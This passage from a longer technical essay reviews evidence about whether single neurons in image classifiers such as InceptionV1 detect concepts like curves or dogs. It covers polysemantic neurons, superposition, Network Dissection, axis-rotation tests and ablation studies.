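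Together these tests make a much stronger case for curve detectors than the top images made for fc6.1199, the supposed monarch neuron in AlexNet. They show that curves activate the neurons, that the orientation matters, and that any other cause must be rare or weak, though a rare one remains possible. The team expected to spend a week on this family, which has ten neurons out of 10,000, but spent months. The researchers think the extra work confirmed what they had understood at first glance, and that a quick look at the optimized images and photographs is usually enough to identify a neuron's main function correctly. That may be true for curve detectors, but the AlexNet results give reason to doubt it for neurons in later layers.

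People would also expect a vision system to detect curves, so researchers might have found curve detectors partly because they were looking for them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a second family, to which this worry applies less because the researchers hadn't predicted it. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a fire when one side of their patch has fine detail and the other is smooth, as when a hummingbird's feathers stand out against a blurred background. The researchers studied these neurons using optimized images, photographs, drawn patterns and the weights, and the results agreed. Each of the fifteen combines the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine detail and one for coarse, in a different spatial arrangement. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from this family, eight help detect boundaries. This makes sense because a sharp object in front of a blurred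 background has this kind of change along its outline.

### Ten neurons for one concept

Even in this successful case, no single neuron detects curves in general, as a dog neuron would detect dogs. If the ten detectors divided the full circle evenly, each would cover 36 degrees and be the best match for about a tenth of all curves. A detector does not activate for a curve facing the opposite way, so its recall for all curves is low, however precise it is. The same neuron may do very well as a detector of curves in one orientation, such as up and to the left.

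The orientations aren't evenly spaced either, with two wide gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because mixed3b also has neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations, which help fill the gaps. Later work found more curve detectors in mixed3b that exist only as combinations of neurons. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) has since applied the same technique to the network's later layers.

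Curve detectors appear in more than one layer. Conv2d2 has small ones, mixed3a has rougher ones that also respond faintly to the opposite orientation, and mixed3b has clean ones. In mixed4a, neuron 4a:406 looks like another curve detector but responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Whether to call it a curve detector or a detector of tilted circles is partly a matter of judgment.

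Most early neurons that the team understands belong to families like this. Lines and edges come in rotated copies, color detectors come in different hues, and circle detectors come in different sizes, with the small ones in earlier layers. To test whether these families are more than a convenient way for people to sort neurons, Olah and colleagues trained another network with half its neurons forced to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very badly, since nobody had tuned it, but it learned its own versions of the curve, boundary and fur families. This suggests that rotated copies are a natural way to handle these features.

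Each neuron in the curve detector family responds to one kind of curve, unlike a polysemantic neuron such as the one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The concept "curve" is broader than what any one detector responds to. A search for a single dog neuron could fail for the same reason, if the network has separate neurons, each responding to one view or part of a dog. Splitting the concept this way would not make the individual neurons hard to understand.

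### The neuron that best matched "cat"

In the early layers, labels can mislead as badly as top images can. Network Dissection, the method behind the bus neurons in the last section, uses photographs in which people have outlined objects and textures. It names each neuron after the label whose outlined regions best overlap with the places where the neuron fires. In mixed3b, it matches many neurons that look like ordinary curve, boundary or eye detectors weakly to whole objects, which a neuron so close to the pixels could hardly detect.

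The clearest example is 3b:372, the whisker neuron from the first section, whose best match is "cat". Left-pointing whiskers in ImageNet mostly belong to cats and similar animals, so both descriptions fit the photographs fairly well, but the label list includes "cat" and has no entry for whiskers at a particular angle.

The method also gives the label "sky" to a neuron in the first layer of another network. A first-layer neuron covers a patch only a few pixels wide, so it can respond to a color or smooth texture common in skies but cannot distinguish a sky from a blue wall. The neuron's overlap with the label is just 0.06, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but that is still above the method's minimum of 0.04.

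Researchers could test the whisker neuron the same way they tested the curve detectors. If the team is right that it detects left-pointing whiskers, drawn lines that fan out to the left should activate it even without a cat in the image, and lines that fan out to the right should not. Its weights should also come mainly from line and texture detectors at the matching angle. Until someone runs these tests, the whisker interpretation is plausible but has much less evidence than the curve interpretation.

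### Why early features might fit single neurons

Unlike later features, early ones come in few kinds, occur in nearly every photograph, and are only a few steps of computation away from the pixels. These differences might explain why single neurons often suit them.

The survey supports the first of these differences. Two families make up most of conv2d0, while mixed3b has more than a dozen and many neurons that don't fit any. A layer with fewer things to detect has less need for neurons that each detect several. But the survey shows only that layers with more families also have more hard-to-name neurons. Testing the explanation would mean changing how many features a network needs while keeping its number of neurons fixed. Researchers have done this with very small networks and synthetic data, but not with InceptionV1. The extra curve detectors that exist only as combinations of neurons suggest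 that even the early layers have more features to represent than neurons.

How often a feature occurs also matters in those small networks, because rarely active features can share neurons with little interference. This is still a conjecture for image networks, and the measurements of 3b:379 complicate it. Nearly every photograph contains edges, and probably a curve somewhere, but a clear curve with the right orientation is rare at any one position, and most of the neuron's activations are weak.

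The OpenAI team says early neurons are easy to study partly because they are close to the pixels, but that doesn't explain why each neuron should respond to only one feature. Researchers can easily draw thousands of curves to test a curve detector. Doing the same for dog heads takes a three-dimensional model, and heads vary in many more ways than curves. Some of the contrast between early and later layers may therefore reflect how well researchers have been able to test each. Nobody has separated this effect from a real difference in the neurons.

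Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three image networks with different designs, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Detectors for changes from fine to coarse detail recur in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. In every case, the detectors are individual neurons, not combinations of neurons. These matches would be a strange coincidence if training spread early features over arbitrary combinations, so something seems to favor single neurons for these features. But we can't tell from the matches which of the three explanations is correct, because all three would produce them.

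## Dog neurons in the middle layers of the same network

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* includes InceptionV1 neurons for dog eyes in mixed4a, dogs on leashes in mixed4c and dog snouts in mixed4d. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported a large number of neurons for dog-related features in the network, which didn't surprise them because it has to tell about a hundred breeds apart. For some of the neurons that detect dogs' heads, they also used the weights to trace how earlier layers produce the responses.

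### Heads facing left and heads facing right

The OpenAI team found that InceptionV1 detects dog heads in profile with a circuit (a group of neurons and the weights that connect them) that handles left-facing and right-facing heads separately before combining them. A neuron that simply added up evidence for eyes, fur and a snout, regardless of their positions, could also detect both, but it would fire just as strongly for a jumble of those parts.

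The circuit covers four layers. In the first three, neurons come in mirrored pairs, one for a left-facing feature and one for the same feature facing right. The left-facing neurons excite left-facing neurons in the next layer and inhibit right-facing ones, and the right-facing neurons do the reverse. In the fourth layer, some neurons have positive weights from both left-facing and right-facing neurons, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

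A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the inhibition achieves. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one:

L = max(0, l − r)

R = max(0, r − l)

head = L + R

A photograph of a left-facing dog might give l = 8 and r = 3, with r above zero because the eyes and fur fit either direction. L is then 5, R is 0, and the final neuron's activation is 5. A jumble of dog parts might give l = r = 6. Both L and R are then 0 and the final neuron stays inactive, even though the total evidence is slightly higher (12 versus 11).

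Olah and colleagues note that the circuit has some properties of the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The match is imperfect because parts of heads also influence the final neurons through connections that skip the two pathways. A dog facing the camera, which fits both directions about equally, may therefore still activate those neurons.

The positions of the weights fit this account too. Some neurons in the circuit detect a head together with a neck, and respond only when the head is on the correct side. The neurons that combine left-facing and right-facing heads have positive weights that extend from the center in a different direction for each, so the snout ends up at the same point whichever way the head faces.

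If the network relies on these pathways, removing a neuron from one of them should cause errors on animals facing that way. In the talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that the network misclassified animals facing right when the detector for a right-facing head and neck was removed. This is evidence that later layers use the neuron, which pictures of what activates it could not provide. Olah gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. He also refers to animals, not specifically dogs, so the neuron may respond to other animals' heads as well.

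### What neuron 4b:409 detects

The photographs that strongly activate neuron 4b:409 show dogs' heads. Olah considers two explanations other than the neuron being a head detector. It might detect only snouts and have a receptive field large enough to take in the whole head, or it might detect a type of fur that grows only on heads. The photographs can't rule out either explanation, because almost every picture of a dog's head includes both the snout and the fur.

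Feature visualization can separate these explanations because the optimization adds only what raises the activation. For a snout detector, adding eyes in the right place above the snout would not raise the activation. For a fur detector, the optimization could fill the image with fur. The optimized image for 4b:409 instead shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head. This arrangement is better evidence than the eyes alone, because a neuron that ignored it would respond equally well to the same parts scattered about. Eyes also appeared in the first optimized image for a mixed4a neuron that turned out to detect fur.

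So 4b:409 probably detects something like a dog's head. This evidence doesn't measure its precision or recall. Wolves, foxes and bears have heads with the same parts in roughly the same places, so we would need to know how strongly they activate the neuron before calling it a dog detector. Its recall for dogs must also be limited if it only activates when a head is visible.

### Why a breed classifier has many partial dog neurons

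Consider again the perfect dog neuron, whose activation is the same for every dog. Suppose the score for each breed were simply a weighted sum of the activations in one middle layer. (In the real network, several more layers come in between.) The gap between the beagle score and the poodle score would be

s(beagle) − s(poodle) = Σ (w(beagle, i) − w(poodle, i)) aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and w(beagle, i) is its weight toward "beagle". The perfect dog neuron would add the same amount to this gap for every photograph of a dog, so it couldn't help to decide which of them show beagles. That takes neurons whose activations differ between breeds, such as detectors for long snouts, floppy ears or curly fur.

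A perfect dog neuron would still help separate dogs from the 882 non-dog categories, but later layers can also do this by adding up evidence from snouts, ears and fur. Training on breeds therefore creates a strong need for neurons that detect parts and types of dog, and a weaker need for one that responds equally to all dogs.

The known neurons fit this pattern. The neuron for dogs on leashes could have excellent precision, but it misses every dog without a leash. Snout neurons miss dogs whose snouts aren't visible. The fur neuron in mixed4a fires for a suitably colored spoon. The neurons that respond to heads facing either way come closest to the general concept of a dog, since they cover many breeds and more than one pose, but they still detect heads.

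Other image networks have many dog neurons too. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a search through ResNet50v2, a newer network also trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in the last layer before the output, the researchers took the image regions that activated it most and compared them with written labels, using a second network that places matching images and text close together. Over a hundred neurons matched "dog". A label counted as a match if it fit better than an empty one, so the total includes neurons that are fairly loosely related to dogs. Some respond to fur textures specific to particular breeds. Because this layer comes just before the output, the result shows less about the middle of the network.

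### One neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

Other neurons in InceptionV1 respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. The best-known is the one Scott Alexander cited, 4e:55 in layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* showed several images optimized to activate this neuron, with a penalty for resembling each other. They contained cats, foxes and cars, as did photographs that activate it.

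Cats and cars might share a property that people overlook. The front of a car looks a little like a face, with headlights for eyes and a grille for a mouth. If the neuron detected two round shapes above a horizontal one, both cats and cars would activate it, and it would have a single, somewhat abstract meaning.

The optimized images count against this explanation. Olah and colleagues describe the eyes and whiskers of a cat, the shiny fronts of cars, and furry legs, which have no face-like layout. If only the shared layout mattered, whiskers and shiny metal would not raise the activation, and the images should show a generic face-like pattern. The penalty can add irrelevant details, but the neuron also responds to photographs of these things. The cats, cars and legs may still share a property too subtle for people to see, though nothing in the images suggests one.

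The same test gives a different result for some neurons that seem just as strange at first. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, many neurons in mixed4e respond to several concepts, but the concepts usually look alike. One neuron responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, which are round and shallow with something sticking up in the middle. Another responds to turtle shells and to fretted instruments such as guitars. Someone who read only the category labels of the top photographs would call all of these neurons mixtures. But the sombrero neuron may detect a single shape that sombreros and satellite dishes share, and ImageNet has no label for that shape.

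### How cars end up among the dog neurons

Neuron 4e:55 mixes cats with cars, so we need another finding by Olah and colleagues to learn whether dog neurons are mixed as well. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars. Its weights from the previous layer are easy to interpret, and they are positive for windows at the top of its patch and for wheels at the bottom.

The car neuron's outgoing weights don't feed a single car neuron in the next layer, but spread its signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. A photograph of a car therefore activates several dog neurons in that layer. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs by using the other active neurons, if the two seldom appear together.

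Layer mixed4c has a car neuron that appears to respond only to cars, and the mixing with dogs happens afterward. This rules out the explanation that cars and dogs share so many parts that the network can't compute one without the other. Olah and colleagues think mixing lets the network use fewer neurons, an idea they call superposition. We can see from the weights that the mixing occurs, but not why training produced it. The team also describes only one such circuit and doesn't say what share of the dog neurons receive a car signal.

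Counting the images that activate a neuron would be a poor way to detect this kind of mixing, because ImageNet has so many dogs that even a neuron with two meanings can look like a good dog detector. Suppose 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories were cars, and a neuron fired for every dog and car and nothing else. On the 50,000 validation images, it would fire for 5,900 dogs and 500 cars, so its precision for "dog" would be 92%. On a test set with equal numbers of dogs and cars, its precision would be 50%. If cars activated it somewhat less strongly than dogs did, the photographs that activated it most might include no cars.

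Mixed neurons also make the weights much harder to read. In the curve circuits, a positive weight between two curve detectors had an obvious meaning, since a short piece of curve is evidence for a longer one. But if two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, a single weight represents all 5 × 5 = 25 connections between those meanings. The weight passes on the first neuron's activation in the same way whichever of its five meanings activated it, and the second neuron's activation can stand for any of its own five.

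For example, the first neuron might respond to dog snouts and car wheels, among other things, and the second to dog heads and buses. A positive weight between them makes sense from snouts to heads and from wheels to buses, but not from snouts to buses. The network can't remove that connection without also removing the useful ones, so other neurons have to cancel the error. A researcher who looks at this weight alone therefore can't tell which of the 25 connections matter. The problem grows with each layer. A path through four neurons, the length of the dog-head circuit, would have 5⁴ = 625 possible readings if each neuron had five meanings. The dog-head circuit is readable because the team could give each neuron in it one main meaning.

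### Several views of one thing, or several things

One neuron responds to dog heads facing either left or right. Its optimized image looks odd, and Olah and colleagues describe the geometry as impossible, though very informative. They call any neuron that responds to several different cases multifaceted. A polysemantic neuron is a multifaceted neuron whose cases are unrelated. The head detector isn't polysemantic, because both its cases are views of a dog's head. Similarly, *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron in mixed5a that responds to several different-looking kinds of ball.

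Whether the things a neuron responds to count as related depends on how broad a concept one accepts. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies a neuron that responds to both airplanes and airports as monosemantic, but concedes that monosemantic and polysemantic neurons are sometimes impossible to separate because a broad concept may cover several narrower ones. A neuron that responds to dogs and cats could be a mixture of two concepts or a neuron for pets. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) says the judgment also depends on the test images and the procedure, and doesn't treat either term as having a fixed formal definition.

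SemanticLens describes a neuron for mop-like texture in ResNet50, an earlier, less-trained version of the network. The neuron helps detect both mops and Komondors, a dog breed with a white, corded coat that looks like a mop. ResNet50v2 has a separate neuron for the breed. Someone who thinks in terms of objects would call the shared neuron polysemantic, while someone who thinks in terms of textures would say it has one meaning. The texture description explains more, because it predicts that a shaggy white rug would also activate the neuron.

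Even allowing for this kind of vagueness, 4e:55 responds to more than one concept. "Cat" covers its cat faces and cat legs, but no useful concept includes those and the fronts of cars while leaving out most other things. The car signal in the dog neurons is a similar case. So some neurons clearly respond to one concept, others clearly respond to several, and the classification of those in between depends partly on the person doing it.

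### Is there "nothing representing 'dog'"?

InceptionV1 has neurons that detect dogs' eyes, snouts and heads. The evidence for the head detectors includes the weights that produce their responses. Alexander's claim on Astral Codex Ten that deep in the middle of a network "there's nothing representing 'dog'" is therefore false of InceptionV1, if he means that no neuron responds to dogs.

His claim is better supported if he means that no single neuron represents the whole concept of a dog and nothing else. There are many known dog neurons, and each covers only a part, a pose or a situation. Some also carry a signal for cars. These are separate reasons, because a network could have fifty neurons that each represent only one aspect of dogs and still have no single neuron for dogs.

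Alexander later made a similar claim in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*. He wrote that researchers looked for a neuron that always fires when an AI is thinking about cats, and learned that "nothing like that existed". He was writing about language models, but the wording fits the findings on InceptionV1 better than his earlier claim does. It includes the word "always", and a neuron that detects heads or snouts can't fire for every image of a dog.

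Even so, the evidence isn't proof. The researchers who found the dog neurons reported no precision or recall for dogs as a whole, and they hadn't examined every neuron equally well. In his talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, about 845 of those 3,000 are early neurons, so the team understood about 2,150 of the roughly 8,900 later neurons, or 24%. The other 76% aren't necessarily polysemantic, since a neuron can have one meaning that nobody has worked out. A neuron that fires for nearly all dogs and little else could conceivably be among them, though a team that spent thousands of hours on this network would probably have noticed it.

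### Does mixing increase with depth?

The drop from 80% to 24% suggests that single neurons become harder to understand in later layers, and so does the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. The appendix first mentions neurons with several unrelated concepts in mixed4d. In mixed5a, the optimized images become harder to interpret, although many neurons still have quite specific meanings. By mixed5b, the last of these layers, the images are mostly nonsensical collages. But these are impressions from looking at pictures, and concepts in later layers are harder to recognize even when a neuron has only one. A proper test needs a measure of how much neurons mix concepts that works equally well at every depth.

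Gupta and Kumar (2025) proposed such a measure in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* and applied it to ResNet-50. For each neuron, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most and used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to turn each patch into a list of 512 numbers. They then sorted the patches into two to five clusters. Three scores measure how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' categories and how clearly a text label fits each cluster. They compared each score with a random baseline, converted the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance, and multiplied the three numbers.

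Neurons in layer4 scored much higher than those in layer3, with a median above layer3's 75th percentile. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. But layer3 and layer4 are the last two of the network's four main stages, so the result can't show how early layers compare with middle ones. The baseline for the first score also has a serious problem.

To create that baseline, they rotated all 50 patch vectors together in the 512-dimensional space and clustered them again. A rotation R leaves the similarity between any two vectors unchanged:

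(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

The separation score depends only on the distances between patches, which the rotation doesn't change. Every neuron should therefore match its own baseline and get 0.5. Clustering starts from random positions, so two runs might differ slightly, but neither the real nor the rotated data should score higher on average.

Gupta and Kumar report a very different result. They tested each score by measuring how often a real neuron scores higher than a baseline neuron, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means always.

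| Score | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of clusters | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Match with image categories | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Clear text labels | 0.820 | 0.874 |
| All three multiplied | 0.940 | 0.987 |

The first row should be about 0.5 in both columns. The researchers correctly say in their method description that rotations preserve distances, but they later attribute the near-perfect result to the rotations destroying the geometric structure. Either their program did something other than what they describe, or the numbers are wrong. The combined score for layer4 is also 0.599 in the text but 0.987 in the table.

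The other two scores are also higher in layer4, so some difference between the layers might remain without the first score, though not necessarily a difference in polysemanticity. If a dog neuron's patches fell into one cluster of poodles and one of beagles, the clusters would match the image categories perfectly, even though the neuron had a single meaning. Neurons near the output are more likely to produce such clusters because the network is about to sort images into those categories. The text-label score has a different flaw. It measures how much better the best label fits each cluster than the second-best, but it doesn't measure whether the clusters have different labels, so two clusters of dogs could both score well.

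The examples show the same confusion, because "dog faces" appears among the typical responses of high-scoring neurons in layer4, yet the researchers' example of a low-scoring neuron, channel 1721, also responds consistently to dog faces. Channel 1721 is a useful addition to the list of dog neurons in other networks, though the evidence comes only from its top patches. The claim about depth is weakly supported without a sound baseline and a test on the earlier layers.

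An older experiment with human participants found no general decline in interpretability with depth. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 neurons from nine networks, including InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For most networks, accuracy was only weakly related to a layer's position. The exceptions were two networks trained on 400 million web images, whose later layers were easier to interpret than their early ones.

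This result doesn't fit well with the simple idea that early neurons are clear and later ones are not, but the test doesn't measure mixing directly. A participant who has seen cat faces and car fronts among the examples can correctly choose a car over a tree, so even 4e:55 could get a high score. For InceptionV1, the researchers also left out the first three layers, which contain the simplest edge and line detectors. Including those neurons might have produced a clearer trend.

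The same experiment is a reason for caution about dog neurons identified from their strongest responses. For two versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new photographs that produced slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimized images. People had learned what activates the neuron most, but not much about its ordinary behavior. The researchers did not run the harder test on InceptionV1, where feature visualization works unusually well because earlier researchers had mostly tuned the method on that network.

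More recent studies have better measures but compare networks instead of layers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses 13,400 responses from 377 people to compare six vision transformers, a newer design of image network, and it tests features that a second network extracts from the activations, not single neurons. The SemanticLens researchers do measure single neurons. They split each neuron's top images into two clusters, represent each cluster by a vector, v₁ or v₂, and calculate

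polysemanticity = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

The score is near 0 when the two clusters have similar content and rises as they become less alike. Two clusters of dogs should therefore score low, and a cluster of cats paired with a cluster of cars should score higher. Gupta and Kumar's measure doesn't ensure this. The SemanticLens measures agreed well with human judgments, with correlations above 0.74. The researchers found more polysemanticity in narrow networks such as ResNet18 than in wider ones, which fits the idea that neurons take on several meanings when there are too few of them. But they compared only the last layer before the output, so the result doesn't show whether the middle layers are more mixed than the early ones.

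## Tests that rotate a layer's axes or remove its neurons

Researchers found the dog neurons in InceptionV1 by examining neurons one at a time. That can't show whether neurons are a better place to look than any other direction in the layer. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and an image's activation along it is

v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

where the a's are the neurons' activations and the v's are the weights of the combination. A single neuron is the direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. If most directions matched some recognizable concept, there would be nothing remarkable about a neuron that matches "dog". It's also possible that a neuron responds to dogs but later layers hardly use it, so researchers have removed neurons to see what the network loses.

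### Random directions judged by eye

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared individual neurons with random directions, which are random combinations of neurons in a layer. They used AlexNet and a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and collected the images that most strongly activated each neuron or direction. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. One random direction in the digit network responded most strongly to a row of 2s, which the researchers described as sharing a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

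This is weak evidence, because the researchers judged a few rows of images by eye and had no score to compare. Random directions could also pass this test simply because the layer gives similar images similar activations, which would tend to make the images furthest along any direction look alike. Like other methods based on top images, the test doesn't cover the rest of the dataset, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge.

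### Counting detectors with labeled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgment with a count. They combined several collections of labeled images into one called Broden, which has 1,197 labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, colors and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, while texture and scene labels cover whole images. The method scores each neuron in four steps:

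1. Set the neuron's threshold so that its activation exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each label, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labeled by the number that are either, adding up over all the images.
4. If the highest of these overlap scores is above 0.04, count the neuron as a detector for that label.

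A layer's score is the number of different labels for which it has at least one detector.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a neuron and a label each mark 10,000 pixels, they need to share only about 770 to pass. But even a perfect detector may be unable to score high, because the first step limits what share of pixels the neuron can mark. If a label covered 2% of all pixels, a neuron that marks 0.5% could score at most about 0.25.

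In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked the labels given to neurons in an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes. They compared the labels with descriptions that people had written after seeing the image patches that most activate each neuron, and sorted the descriptions that other people confirmed.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
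|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| With a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colors | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures and materials | 19 | 55 | 66 | 81 | 31 |
| Parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colors and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. The share of neurons with a confirmed description rises from 59% in conv1 to 76% in conv5, so neurons don't seem to get less clear with depth. However, a description only had to fit most of the top patches, so a neuron that also responds to other things could easily pass. People accepted Network Dissection's label for 71% of the neurons with confirmed descriptions in conv5, but only 37% of those in conv1. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that conv1 neurons detect.

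Broden has a label for "dog" that covers every breed, so the method avoids the problem that ImageNet's categories cause for a dog neuron. On their project page, Bau and colleagues list dog detectors in three networks trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, none of which is "dog". The best ones score 0.216 in ResNet-152, 0.205 in VGG-16 and 0.203 in GoogLeNet, where the detector is in layer 4e. This is the same design and layer as the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, but with different training. Overlap combines precision and recall:

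overlap = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.216 means both are about 36%. These are shares of pixels rather than photographs. A neuron that fires on the head of every dog would still miss the pixels of the dogs' bodies, so it could find dogs far more reliably than its score suggests. Other neurons respond to more than their labels describe. In the same layer of GoogLeNet, one neuron responds to both horses and dogs, and another to both airplanes and white ellipsoids.

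### Turning the axes

Rotating a layer's axes replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons without losing any information. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one with activation d for dogs and one with activation c for cars. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (d + c)/√2

u₂ = (c − d)/√2

The value u₁ goes up for both dogs and cars, and u₂ goes up for cars and down for dogs. Neither matches one concept anymore, but a later layer can still recover the dog signal exactly, because d = (u₁ − u₂)/√2.

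Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of conv5, a layer of 256 neurons in an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 neurons. They scored the new axes the same way as the neurons, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced the number by less.

Rotating a layer's activations leaves the network's classifications exactly the same if the rest of the network first reverses the rotation. If Q is the rotation and a is the list of activations, applying the reverse rotation Qᵀ gives QᵀQa = a, which restores the original activations. So a layer can be equally useful for classification whether or not its axes match concepts.

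This is much better evidence than the rows of images from 2013, and it contradicts the conclusion drawn from them, at least for this layer. If concepts lay equally along all directions, a rotation should have swapped some concepts for others and left the total about the same. Instead, the rotated axes matched only a fifth as many concepts as the neurons did. Some random directions therefore still pass the low threshold of 0.04, and people who saw only the top images for those directions could well have found them meaningful.

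How well concepts line up with neurons also depends on training. Bau and colleagues trained another version of the network with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations to a common average and spread. This version was slightly more accurate (50.5% compared with 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. The researchers suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training.

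The number of neurons also affects how many concepts have a detector. The team removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and widened conv5 from 256 neurons to 768. Accuracy was half a point lower than in the standard network, but many more concepts had a detector. This fits the lower polysemanticity that the SemanticLens researchers found in wide networks, although the wider AlexNet also differed in other ways. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, hardly increased the number of concepts with detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached its limit in separating concepts, or that more concepts would not help it recognize scenes.

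### Why the neuron axes can be special

If a network only multiplied activations by weights and added them up, training would not favor the neuron axes over other directions, because the next layer's weights could undo any rotation. ReLU, the step that replaces negative totals with zero, breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the totals before ReLU are 3 for dogs and −3 for cars. ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, which keeps the evidence for a dog. If we rotate the axes first, the totals become u₁ = 0 and u₂ ≈ −4.2, and ReLU removes that evidence by setting both to 0.

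A feature with its own neuron can have its own cutoff. By adjusting the constant b, training can keep the dog neuron from responding to weak evidence of dogs without affecting the car signal. If two neurons share the dog and car signals, whether a weak dog signal gets through also depends on the strength of the car signal.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) make a related argument, predicting that neurons that are often active alone would be easier to interpret. When only one neuron in a layer is active, it has to carry everything the layer passes on about the image. Three neurons, for example, have eight possible combinations of positive and negative totals. After ReLU, one combination leaves all three neurons active, three leave two active, three leave only one active and one leaves none. As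 the researchers expected, neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 tended to be less interpretable if their activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer. This correlation supports their explanation but doesn't establish it.

ReLU encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but it doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron. For example, neuron 4e:55 is immediately followed by a ReLU and still responds to both cats and cars.

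### Combinations that score higher than neurons

The rotation test compares neurons with random directions, so some chosen directions could still be better than neurons. Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions in the ResNet50 trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They recorded the activations of the 256 neurons in an early layer and used k-means clustering to group images with similar activation patterns. They then used each group's average pattern as a direction. To score a direction, they took the five images with the highest activation along it and used a second network to measure how similar those images were.

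The cluster directions scored higher on average than both the neurons and the directions from a sparse autoencoder, which learns a list of directions that are rarely active. They were also more predictable than neurons in an automated version of the two-photograph test that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people. This held for images with moderate activations as well as the strongest ones. The advantage was largest when the automated judge compared only colors and smallest when it compared categories such as "dog".

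One reason to be careful with this result is that the method favors cluster directions over neurons, because K-means groups similar activations and the score is higher when images are similar. Consistent with this, Klindt and colleagues found the same gap in an untrained network, which could not yet have learned to store concepts in combinations of neurons. Training changed the kind of similarity, from mostly color toward categories. Another reason is that the judge's choices matched people's only moderately well even in early layers, with an agreement of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

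They also added together the activations of each pair of neurons in the layer. Most pairs were less interpretable than the better of the two neurons, but a good number were more interpretable. The most interpretable neurons benefited least from pairing. This agrees with the rotation test, since randomly mixing neurons usually reduces interpretability, even though some mixtures improve it.

The same analysis gave similar results for the brain. One dataset has recordings from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects, while the animals saw 447 faces and 932 other objects. Groups of sites formed directions for faces, round objects and keyboard keys, among other things, and their advantage over single sites was at least as large as in the ResNet50. A second dataset covers 159 cells in an area specialized for faces. The cluster directions scored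 higher than single cells there too, although the researchers who first analyzed the data had argued that single cells encode meaningful features. K-means may favor the clusters here too, and a brain has no untrained version to compare with.

### Removing neurons one at a time

Even if neurons are better than random directions, the network might not rely on the most selective ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons, which means setting their activations to zero for every image, and measuring how much worse the network performed. They used a small network for the MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. If the networks relied most on selective neurons, removing those neurons should reduce performance the most.

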